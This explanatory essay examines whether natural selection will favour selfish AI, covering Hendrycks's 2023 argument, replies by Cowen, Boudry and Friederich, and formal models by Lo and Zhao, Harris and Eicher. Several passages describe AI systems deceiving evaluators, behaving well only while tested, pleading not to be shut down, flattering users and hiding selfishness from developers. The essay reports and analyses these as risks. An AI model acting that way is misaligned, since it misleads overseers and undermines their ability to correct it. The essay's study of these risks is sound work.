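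Physical errors would also be much more common than undetected errors in the instructions. Drexler's 1992 plan for a minimal assembler (a machine that builds things atom by atom) could tolerate one error in 10^8 operations, and Freitas and Merkle give an expected rate of one in 10^15 for mature systems. A carbon machine weighing 10^-15 kg, about as much as a bacterium, has about 50 billion atoms. If placing each atom takes one operation, about one machine in 20,000 would have a misplaced atom even at the mature rate. Almost all such errors would be harmless, fatal or confined to one machine, but in a huge population some errors might reproduce themselves.

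Yudkowsky therefore argues that prions would make little difference to reproduction, not that they would never occur. He compares a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds with one that has a helpful prion and takes 999.99999 seconds, an advantage of one part in 10^8. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler described a replicator in 1986 that had a billion atoms and worked at a million atoms per second, which gives the same copying time of 1,000 seconds. At that speed, leaving out one atom saves a millionth of a second, a tenth of the saving in Yudkowsky's example.

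### How many generations fit on a planet

Such an advantage might still add up over enough generations. To estimate how many there would be, suppose that a single machine of 10^-15 kg starts copying itself, and that all its descendants survive and keep copying until they have used up the whole Earth. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kg, enough for 6 × 10^39 machines. Reaching that number takes about 132 doublings, since 2^132 is about 5 × 10^39. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, this would take about 37 hours. Heat, energy supply and the work of digging would make a real swarm far slower, but would not change the number of doublings. Even the ordinary matter of the observable universe, about 10^53 kg, would allow only about 226 doublings.

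In the time ordinary machines double 132 times, machines with the prion double 132.0000013 times. The ratio of prion machines to ordinary machines grows by a factor of 1.0000009, so if prion machines began as 1% of the population, they would end as 1.0000009%.

The result depends on both assumptions. A physical defect might save more time than it takes to place a few atoms, for instance by leaving out a slow, unnecessary step. If one of the first 10,000 machines copied itself 10% faster, its descendants would make up about a quarter of the final population. A defect that disabled an off-switch would have an even larger effect.

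The assumption that no machines die matters just as much. If machines kept dying as fast as new ones appeared, with the same doubling time, an advantage of one part in 10^8 would carry a variant from 1% to 99% of the population in about 42,000 years. Yudkowsky expects few machines made of diamond to die, because diamond is far more stable than protein. Once they had consumed the Earth, they would need only occasional repairs, and he estimates that less than one generation would pass before the Sun died. He finds this the most frightening thing about runaway nanomachines, because nothing interesting would ever happen on Earth again.

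### When copying is not exact enough

Copying can also be too poor for evolution. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Suppose a design has ν symbols and copying changes each one with probability μ. A copy is then perfect with a probability of about e^(−μν). If the intact design leaves s times as many copies as its damaged versions, it keeps its place in the population only while s × e^(−μν) is greater than 1. The highest tolerable error rate is therefore:

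μ_max = ln(s) / ν

Above a certain copying error rate, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the design is lost. Doubling the length of a design halves this limit. For a billion-bit design that is copied twice as often as its damaged versions, the limit is about 7 × 10^-10 per bit. The assumed rate of 10^-12 is 700 times lower, even without a checksum.

Living things copy their DNA accurately enough to preserve what selection has built, but with enough errors to supply variation. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* gives the error rate of the enzyme that copies DNA as one per 10,000 to 100,000 letters. Proofreading and repair reduce this to one per billion to one per ten billion. At one error per billion letters, a human cell acquires six or seven new mutations each time it divides. A designer can aim for far greater accuracy, because a designed machine does not need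 mutations to improve.

Some astronomers argue that self-copying space probes launched by any earlier civilisation should have filled the galaxy by now. Axel Kowald, who studies ageing, applies a related idea to these probes in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), and suggests that copying errors build up until their lineages fail. He starts from Leslie Orgel's 1963 work on ribosomes, which build the proteins for new ribosomes and might therefore pass on their own faults. Later models showed that the error rate stabilises if ribosomes are accurate enough. Otherwise, errors increase with each generation until the cell can no longer make proteins.

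In Kowald's model, each probe functions 95% as well as its parent. Worse probes take longer to build copies, and those below 10% of the original quality cannot build any, so the line dies out after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get past 225 light years. The errors are all in the hardware, like Yudkowsky's prions, so the line dies out even if every bit in the probes' computers is copied exactly.

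The 5% figure is an assumption, and Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid the decline. He argues that they would have no reason to, because more accurate probes take longer to copy and the engineers would not live to see distant results. His argument holds only if every civilisation makes the same choice.

The model also assumes that every probe in a generation is equally bad. If some copies lost 3% and others 7%, the better ones would reproduce sooner and for longer, so selection would work against the decline. But relying on selection would bring back the process that the Foresight Institute's guidelines are meant to prevent. Designers could instead have each new part measured against something that cannot deteriorate. Since 2019 physicists have defined all the basic units of measurement by constants of nature, such as the speed of light. A machine that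 calibrated its tools this way would not have to rely on its parent's dimensions, though its measuring instruments would still need to work.

Self-replicating space probes may fail before they have a chance to evolve. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist suspects that the main limits are the ageing of materials over journeys of 10,000 years or more and the difficulty of making every part from raw rock.

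### Preserving an AI system's goals

Software avoids most of these physical problems, because a program can move to new hardware without inheriting the old machine's wear. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) use this to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly. Institutions run by such systems could then pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

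Error correction handles small faults, and copies in many places protect against large ones. Suppose ten sites hold the same file, each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed by a disaster each year, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10^-20, or about one in 100 million over a trillion years. This calculation assumes that disasters are independent, and Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for worldwide catastrophes and for intelligent action.

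Preserving a system's file exactly does not guarantee that its goals will stay the same. If the goals were stored separately from everything the system learned, copying them exactly would be enough. But in today's neural networks, no separate part of the file contains the goals, so further training can change them. An institution could keep an untouched copy of the original system and consult it about disputed cases, but that copy might misjudge circumstances that nobody had imagined when it was made. The argument is therefore much stronger on storage than on competent pursuit of the goals over millions of years.

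Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable regimes might become permanent, accepts the claim about error correction and regards it as a danger. It notes that human dictatorships change when one leader succeeds another, whereas a digital ruler need not change at all. Its proposed remedies include adding random noise to such a system's weights (the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour), restarting it regularly and designing it to stop working after a time. Noise would probably make the system worse at everything, and a system able to rewrite itself could remove the scheduled restarts. The Foresight Institute's termination dates would also limit how long a machine runs, but the concern there was that machines would change.

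### Changes that people make on purpose

Encryption also has drawbacks that could lead designers to abandon it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader called encryption a substantial competitive handicap, because an encrypted machine must keep decrypting its instructions and cannot adapt to new threats or surroundings. The reader expected these disadvantages to lead eventually to machines that do evolve. Another replied that fragile machines were worth having because they might avoid the arms race in which organisms use much of their energy for defence.

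Decryption may add little overhead for a machine that needs its instructions only once per copy. The inability to adapt is a more serious drawback, though designers can issue a new version when conditions change. Whether designers would accept these limits depends partly on their rivals. The Foresight Institute's guidelines are voluntary, and they recommend putting those who ignore them at a competitive disadvantage where possible. Without such a penalty, buyers might choose cheaper, more adaptable machines over encrypted ones, however accurately the encrypted ones copy their instructions.

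A more basic limit of these safeguards is that they don't prevent deliberate editing. A checksum shows whether a copy matches its reference, but not whether the reference is good. Anyone who controls the design can change it, calculate a new checksum and encrypt the result. The safeguards then protect the changed design as well as they protected the original. Some computer viruses even decrypt themselves, alter their code and encrypt it again.

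Yudkowsky's argument about accidental variation is strong, but it has much less force where people keep producing new variants, as AI developers do when they modify model files. Exact copying then preserves every edit. If people copied an edited version twice as often as the original, it would go from 1% to 99% of all copies in about 13 rounds, even with no copying errors.

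## The 2023 argument that competition will select for selfish AI

AI developers deliberately produce new variants of their systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection therefore applies to AI and will favour systems that spread at people's expense. Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper for a wide audience. It is mainly about future AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision.

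The argument has two premises:

- Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's control over which systems succeed.
- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish. In one passage he says only that evolutionary forces could make them selfish, but in lecture slides with the same title as the paper he claims that advanced AI systems will be selfish. His premises are about what may happen and what tends to happen, so they support only the weaker claim.

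### Why competition might take over

Hendrycks illustrates the first premise with a hypothetical story. Companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits on how to pursue them. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the same options and a few more, so it generally does better. Companies also save money by checking their agents' work less often. Those that keep checking carefully lose business, and companies with weaker agent designs copy the stronger designs.

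None of this would happen without rivals. Hendrycks also describes a scenario in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies AI to everybody and its researchers' intentions determine what the systems are like, but he considers it highly improbable.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger, but its decisions are much harder to explain. This trend does not show that opacity helped any system to spread. By Godfrey-Smith's causal test, opacity may have spread only because it accompanied better performance. If so, a developer who found an equally capable but transparent design could adopt it without losing customers, whereas removing a harmful trait that itself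 attracts customers would drive some of them away.

### How AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects variation because armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI. A group of varied systems also tends to make better decisions than a single system, and is less vulnerable to a shared weakness.

Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and counts any non-zero resemblance between one version and the next as enough. Developers can copy a system, modify it or train a new one to imitate it. Even when they train from scratch, they reuse successful designs and data. He adds that retention does not require reproduction, because the Price equation requires only similarity between successive versions. In one of his examples, Microsoft issued the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's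 design had spread to a rival's product by horizontal transmission.

Hendrycks counts copying, imitation and wider use towards an AI system's fitness. Being useful raises fitness, but so does merely seeming useful. People who train AI systems reward the answers they believe to be true, so a system that tells them what they expect to hear can do better than one that corrects them. Dependence also raises fitness, because a company will be more hesitant to switch off a system that runs its daily operations than one it seldom uses.

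The claim about non-zero retention is correct if it means only that selection has some effect. But a trait spreads only if its advantage makes up for the copies that lose it. In the earlier example of corrected programs, removing the trait from 15% of the carriers' descendants cancelled a 20% advantage. A rare trait with a twofold advantage can spread as long as more than half of the copies keep it.

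In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions based on Godfrey-Smith's. The trait must be part of the reason its carriers leave more information behind. New versions must also retain it "without developmental bias", meaning that they must not systematically tend to differ from old ones in that trait. Developers create such a tendency when they test each new version and train the trait away, so AI systems do not automatically meet the stricter conditions.

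### A broad definition of selfishness

Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it spreads its carrier's information at the expense of others, with or without intent. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mothers are then ready to mate sooner, so the behaviour spreads without any malice.

Because the definition is about information rather than individuals, even self-sacrifice can count as selfish. For example, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder protects relatives that carry much of the same information. Similarly, Hendrycks often calls an AI system selfish if it helps other AI systems but not people.

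This definition makes the second premise easier to defend, since selection favours whatever spreads, but it covers very different things. Hendrycks's examples include a system that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals, one that pleads with users not to turn it off, and one that automates a task and leaves people jobless. By that standard, the power loom was also selfish, because it put hand weavers out of work. If companies adopt AI systems that replace workers, that supports the mildest form of Hendrycks's conclusion, but it is not evidence that companies will adopt systems that deceive them.

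### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Animals often help each other, so natural selection does not always produce ruthlessness. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such help and argues that the mechanisms they describe give people little protection from advanced AI.

Kin selection favours helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 that it does so when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the recipient exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so kin selection favours helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the loss. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his conclusion that kin selection would lead AI systems to favour their own kind, because they have far more in common with each other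 than with people. He points out that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not want AI systems to treat them as people treat cows.

Hamilton's rule concerns only the information responsible for the helpful behaviour, so language models do not count as related to people merely because they learn a great deal of human culture from human writing. Helping people would satisfy the rule only if those people were especially likely to pass that behaviour on to further AI systems.

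Reciprocity favours helping those who can help in return, so Hendrycks thinks it will work only while people have something to offer. People seldom cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them, and he expects very capable AI systems to have as little reason to cooperate with people. Group selection, in which cooperative groups outcompete others, fails for a similar reason, because groups that included people would have to do better than groups consisting only of AI systems.

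One objection is that more intelligent systems might also be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths is good for people, and AI systems choose to act on them.

### Why Hendrycks does not separate artificial from natural selection

Boudry and Friederich object at length that developers choose which systems to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to breed. Hendrycks does not find the distinction between artificial and natural selection useful. Godfrey-Smith, whom he cites, also considers it unimportant to biological theory. Hendrycks argues that developers who choose the most competitive system are acting on behalf of the market, whatever their formal authority. If one company chose less selfish but less competitive systems, another would build the selfish ones and outcompete it. It may also be too late to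 withdraw a system once people depend on it.

People can also select only on what they observe. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems might likewise behave well only while people are testing them.

The Price equation applies to both natural and artificial selection, so Hendrycks is right that human choice does not take AI outside Darwinian theory. But the equation does not specify which traits people will choose. Predicting that requires knowing what buyers, developers and regulators want and what they can detect, whether or not their choices are called natural selection.

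### Proposed counter-measures

Hendrycks proposes several layers of protection and considers none of them sufficient alone. Developers could train AI systems to weigh several moral theories, add an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and inspect the systems' internal workings. AI systems could band together to restrain selfish ones. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and urges companies and countries to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures".

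In terms of the Price equation, training and inspection act mainly on transmission, by keeping selfish traits out of new versions. Regulation and international cooperation can also act on selection, by reducing the advantage of selfish traits.

### Three conditions and seven

Hendrycks's list of conditions is much shorter than the one in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*.

| Yudkowsky's seven conditions | Hendrycks's nearest equivalent |
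|---|---|
| 1. The entities replicate | None, since imitation and reuse of designs are enough |
| 2. Their characteristics vary substantially | Variation, with no minimum amount |
| 3. Their reproduction varies substantially | Differential fitness, with no minimum amount |
| 4. Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Implicit in differential fitness, but with no requirement that the correlation last |
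| 5. Characteristics are heritable with high fidelity over a long range | Retention, meaning some resemblance between one version and the next |
| 6. New individuals frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population | None |
| 7. All this stays true through many iterations | Not a condition, though Hendrycks predicts a very large number of generations |

Hendrycks and Yudkowsky conflict most clearly over how accurately features must be inherited. If each version keeps 90% of its predecessor's features, the tenth successor has about 35% of the original features and the fiftieth has about 0.5%. Hendrycks would describe this as fast evolution, because neighbouring versions still resemble each other. By Yudkowsky's standard, such inheritance is far too imprecise to build complex adaptations.

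They also differ over how many generations to expect. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, because AI systems might eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count each cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which they estimate lasts three months to a year. At four cycles a year, Yudkowsky's mutation with a 3% advantage would take 192 years to spread through a population of 100,000, but a faithfully copied trait with a 20% advantage could go from 10% to 90% of the population in six years. The slower pace therefore rules out long sequences of small improvements but still allows a trait with a large advantage to spread quickly.

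Hendrycks's argument has no equivalent of Yudkowsky's requirement that new individuals keep replacing old ones. The omission matters less for software than for nanomachines, because the relevant turnover in AI is in which systems people run. A company that switches to a rival's system changes the population of running systems at once, even if it keeps the old program on a disk.

Yudkowsky's list is longer largely because he asks when selection can build complex adaptations, while Hendrycks asks only when it can make selfish systems common.

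### Choosing takes few bits

The disagreement is largely about where complex variants come from. Suppose a strategy for deceiving evaluators takes 1,000 bits to specify, but training happens to produce it in one model out of 1,000. Singling out that model takes only about ten bits. If people copied it twice as often as the others, it would make up half of all copies after about ten rounds.

Yudkowsky comments that people design the complex features of companies, while bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information. This does not refute Hendrycks, because a few bits are enough to select among designs that already exist.

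Selection cannot favour a variant that nobody has produced, so Hendrycks still has to show that developers or their training methods will produce selfish variants, and that buyers will prefer them. Training could also spread a trait without selection. If every developer rewarded pleasing answers over true ones, every model might learn to flatter its users, even without any competition between models. In that case, reducing competition between companies would not remove the flattery unless developers also changed how they trained their models.

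### Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered a verbal argument where a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, would be more useful. Cowen wrote that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces such a figure.

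Cowen wanted any model to include two features, the first of which was human choice. At least in the early days of AI, people will copy and recommend the systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen doubted that people would want ruthless assistants, since few try to hire ruthless employees.

The other feature was contracts. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can use them to motivate an agent whose effort is hard to observe, usually by tying rewards to results. Cowen noted that if AI systems are indifferent to risk, people may be able to get the best possible outcome from them. If the systems dislike risk, they will do too little work, but still a fair amount. If they do no work, people may stop investing in them.

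These points weaken the assumption that ruthlessness always wins. A bank may pay extra for an agent that it can trust never to break the law, so strict limits can be a competitive advantage. But a system can please people without benefiting them, as in Hendrycks's example of systems that only seem useful. Contracts have a similar weakness, because they reward agents for the results the principal measures, and a deceptive agent can distort those measurements.

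### A model in which people reward helpful AI

Lo and Zhao, of MIT, use a model that includes the kind of human choice Cowen asked for. In it, lineages of AI systems, such as model families, compete, and each lineage has many running instances. In each cycle, an instance either puts all its resources into its own replication or spends a fraction *c* of them on helping people. The heritable trait is *f*, the share of a lineage's instances that help.

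In ordinary cycles, helping slows a lineage's growth. But each cycle also has a probability *p* of a failure that affects all instances at once, for example because they share infrastructure. The instances then need people to restore them. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people favor helpful instances.

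In the simplest case, people never make mistakes, AI systems cannot restore themselves, and there are no rewards in ordinary cycles. After a failure, a lineage recovers in proportion to *f*. In an ordinary cycle, it grows in proportion to 1 − *cf*. Because growth compounds, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth eventually outnumbers the rest. Leaving out terms that do not depend on *f*, that average is:

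p ln(f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or at *f* = 1 if *p* exceeds *c*. If failures occur in one cycle out of 20 and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, selection favours a lineage in which half the instances help. A lineage that never helps grows faster until the first failure, which wipes it out. Helpfulness works like insurance against these failures, so it can spread even if the instances have no concern for people.

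The insurance is fragile. With the same numbers, if people direct their help correctly only 80% of the time, the favoured share of helpful instances falls from 50% to 18%, and below about 74% accuracy it falls to zero. Even if people make no mistakes, helping also disappears once a lineage can restore itself about 53% as well as people can.

Rewards in ordinary cycles can have a much larger effect. Suppose people give the instances they favour a bonus worth a fraction *B* of an instance's normal growth. Selection then favours lineages in which every instance helps, provided that:

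(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

With 80% accuracy, a bonus of about 17% is enough to offset a 10% disadvantage. This supports Cowen's point about human choice, as long as people can tell which systems benefit them.

Other results support Hendrycks. If helpful AI makes people richer and all lineages gain equally, selection does not favour helpfulness, just as it did not favour Yudkowsky's "Frodo gene". Reciprocity can also break down as AI systems become more independent. Even if they never get better at restoring themselves, a growing AI population can spread limited human help so thinly that helping people no longer gives an AI system a selective advantage. Selection may also favour some helpfulness, but less than people need to survive.

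Lo and Zhao also treat people's willingness to evaluate AI carefully as a trait that evolves over human generations. Careful evaluation takes effort, and others share the benefits, so the trait may die out. This part of the model is less convincing, because companies and governments can change how they evaluate AI within months. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, and different costs or failure rates would change all the thresholds.

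### Models in which AI systems design or imitate their successors' strengths

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors. People set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power to give its descendants, but they do not control what it designs. Selection in this model favours lineages that keep producing successful designers, so a program that does well now can still lose out in the long run.

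Harris shows that fitness need not increase even when each program closely resembles its predecessor. If each program's only successor is similar but slightly less fit, fitness keeps falling. He then adds a condition called η-locking, under which every program has at least a small fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy that has the same fitness and only copies itself. Locked copies preserve past successes, much as Yudkowsky's high-fidelity inheritance does. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest level that any program can reach. Harris proves that locking is sufficient for this result but does not show that it is necessary.

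He then applies the result to deception. If fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a separate one from deceiving human evaluators, then with locking and bounded fitness, selection drives both to their maximum. If two equally capable lineages start with equal numbers, but deception raises one's growth by 10% per generation, that lineage outnumbers the other by 117 to 1 after 50 generations.

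The result depends on deception bringing a net gain. If evaluators caught it often enough and cut off the computing power of deceptive programs, then by the same mathematics, selection would favour honesty. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the incentive to deceive human evaluators, but programs could still gain by exploiting flaws in the tests.

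In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examines such flaws by simulation. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value to the world and a separate effect on the model's score in an alignment test. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value.

When a belief's value and its effect on the score are unrelated, a quarter of the available beliefs are deceptive. In the simplest simulation, selection raises their share to about 35%, because it removes beliefs that lower the score, whatever their value. When value and score match perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remain. The strength of selection mostly affects speed. Deceptive beliefs ended up at 19% to 21% across the range of strengths Eicher tried.

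Hendrycks emphasises the intensity of competition, but in this simulation the quality of the test affects the outcome more. In a more complex version, Eicher found that deception fell significantly only when evaluators improved, the tests changed over time and new beliefs kept appearing.

### Wider versions of the claim

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates Hendrycks's argument in a survey of AI dangers. Later work often treats selection as one pressure among several. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list selection pressures among seven risk factors for groups of interacting AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) discuss "gradual disempowerment", which Lo and Zhao summarise as the idea that growing reliance on AI may slowly erode human influence. This could happen even if no AI system deceived anyone, as long as people and institutions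 that relied more on AI kept outcompeting those that relied on it less.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models a related process, in which selection acts on people's habits instead of on AI systems. People can avoid AI, use it to complement their skills or let it replace those skills. In the model, both ways of using AI do better than avoiding it, but the habit of letting AI replace skills can then spread through a population that uses it as a complement.

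## Whether human control makes AI evolution like breeding

Hendrycks counts developers' choices as part of natural selection. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) reply that these choices make AI systems unlikely to evolve as wild animals did. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced animals that obey people, so the conditions alone are not enough to predict what kind of AI systems will emerge.

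Boudry and Friederich call AI development a case of domesticated evolution, in which people control which variants reproduce. Feral evolution begins when domesticated replicators escape that control and reproduce on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral evolution of highly capable AI systems would be dangerous. They disagree with him about how much protection human control gives before AI systems escape it, and about how close that escape is.

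### How AI development departs from the standard case

Mutations in wild organisms arise regardless of what the organism needs, whereas engineers change an AI system because they expect the change to help. Engineers don't fully understand these systems, so they still rely partly on trial and error, as aircraft designers do. But they understand enough to make large changes or start from scratch, while organisms mostly change in small steps. Harris draws a similar contrast between DNA mutations, which are random and roughly reversible, and AI systems that design their own descendants.

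Inheritance also works differently in AI. In standard Darwinian evolution, an individual inherits only from its parents, so the branches of the family tree stay separate. AI companies borrow improvements from rivals and older products, especially when some developers publish their models. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection becomes less effective when improvements spread this way.

Copying weakens selection between companies, because an inventor gains little lasting advantage from an improvement that every company adopts within months. It does not weaken selection between the improvements themselves, since good ones spread faster when companies can borrow them. Bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance, and they evolve quickly as a result. The biologist Rob Brooks makes this comparison in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, and reports a suggestion that a language model could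 work out what function it lacks, then find and incorporate code that supplies it.

Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on who does the selecting. Even if every new variant arose at random, people would decide which ones to keep. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing against other models. Some developers do use evolutionary methods inside a project, but people still decide what to launch, modify or abandon. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness.

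### The charge that Hendrycks changes definitions

According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, the minimal definition of natural selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. His evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes largely from wild organisms. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources nearly always leaves more offspring. Meeting Lewontin's conditions does not show that AI undergoes this blind process, and natural selection in the broader sense that includes breeding does not imply selfishness.

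The traits that evolved in dogs depended on what breeders wanted. People often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding. Aggression varied, was heritable and affected reproduction, so Lewontin's conditions held, and many breeds became meek. Other breeders selected for aggression and produced fighting dogs.

The comparison with dog breeding is a sound objection to drawing conclusions about AI directly from wild animals. It does not answer Hendrycks's argument that unscrupulous companies will outcompete principled ones, which he repeats in TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. That argument does not rely on wild animals, because it is about what the companies doing the breeding will want.

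The word "selfish" adds to the confusion. Biologists sometimes call genes selfish because they spread as if they were pursuing their own survival. In this sense, the genes of cocker spaniels could be said to use floppy ears and soft fur to manipulate people. Boudry and Friederich consider this description technically acceptable but misleading, since human taste already explains the ears. They would call an AI system selfish only if its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, were among its unconditional goals, and a system can spread very successfully without such goals.

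### Domesticated does not mean safe

Biologists usually define domestication by control of reproduction, not by tameness. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. An army that repeatedly selected the most lethal AI weapons would be domesticating them, so Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

Even well-meaning breeders can get results they did not choose. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a definite aim, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without intending to. He also observed that people can select only on "external and visible characters", while nature acts on every internal organ. Boudry and Friederich quote this passage to show how closely breeding resembles natural selection, but the limit it describes is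 also the main weakness of breeding as a safeguard. They mention potato varieties that turned poisonous, which can happen when breeders unknowingly reactivate dormant genes.

Something similar can happen to AI agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) selected for agents that used less text. The agents' answers became much less accurate, although nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers.

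A selfish AI system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that explaining selfishness this way is close to circular, because the system must already be selfish before it has anything to hide. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. They know of no good reason to expect that. A sudden deception could still cause a catastrophe, but they would not attribute it to natural selection.

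This answer is weaker if training occasionally produces a fully deceptive agent, because selection then only has to fail to remove it. Suppose that among 1,000 models, 100 are openly selfish and another ten hide their selfishness. Each round of testing removes 90% of the openly selfish models and 10% of the hidden ones. After two rounds, about one openly selfish model and eight hidden ones remain. Testing has cut the number of selfish models from 110 to about nine, but nearly all of the remaining ones are the kind it seldom catches.

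### Aviation and nuclear power

Breeding gives safe results only if the breeders want them, and Hendrycks expects competition to push AI developers away from safety. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to two technologies that became safer in competitive industries.

Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and an accident can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources in deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Some analysts now consider its safety rules excessive.

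These cases show that competition does not always make technology more dangerous, but they depended on favourable conditions. A plane crash is public, investigators can usually find its cause, and passengers have an obvious reason to avoid unsafe airlines. Regulators could also define in advance much of what they had to prevent.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear power in two ways. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI has so many uses that nobody can list every way it might go wrong. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand the inner workings of neural networks. Boudry and Friederich argue that neither difference leads to selection for selfish systems, because a widely used system faces many kinds of tests and breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

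They are right that breadth and opacity do not make buyers want selfish AI, but both make it harder to find and remove a selfish trait that arises some other way. The comparison with aviation also has a weakness they do not discuss: the people an AI system harms may not be its buyers. Airline passengers are themselves at risk in an unsafe plane, but a company whose AI agent deceives regulators may profit while others are harmed. Customers will not correct that problem, so it requires regulation or legal liability.

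### Breeders and ecosystems

The debate moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned there about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish two scenarios:

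- **Breeder scenarios:** people set the criteria for success and control reproduction.
- **Ecosystem scenarios:** selection arises from an open environment, and nobody sets the criteria.

Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely match domesticated and feral evolution. Genetic algorithms, which have varied and selected candidate solutions to problems since the 1960s, fit the breeder scenario. Tierra, a computer world in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processing time, is an ecosystem, though a confined one. Müller and colleagues think some current techniques are gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. Boudry objects that people chose the tests that largely decide which of its versions survive.

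Müller and colleagues think evolving AI could be dangerous without becoming more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. AI systems and people also depend on some of the same resources, so an AI system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need. It could also evolve faster than organisms, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design.

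Boudry and Friederich consider AI evolution less Darwinian because its changes are directed, while Müller and colleagues find directed change alarming. Both can be right, because directed change makes evolution faster as well as less like evolution in the wild.

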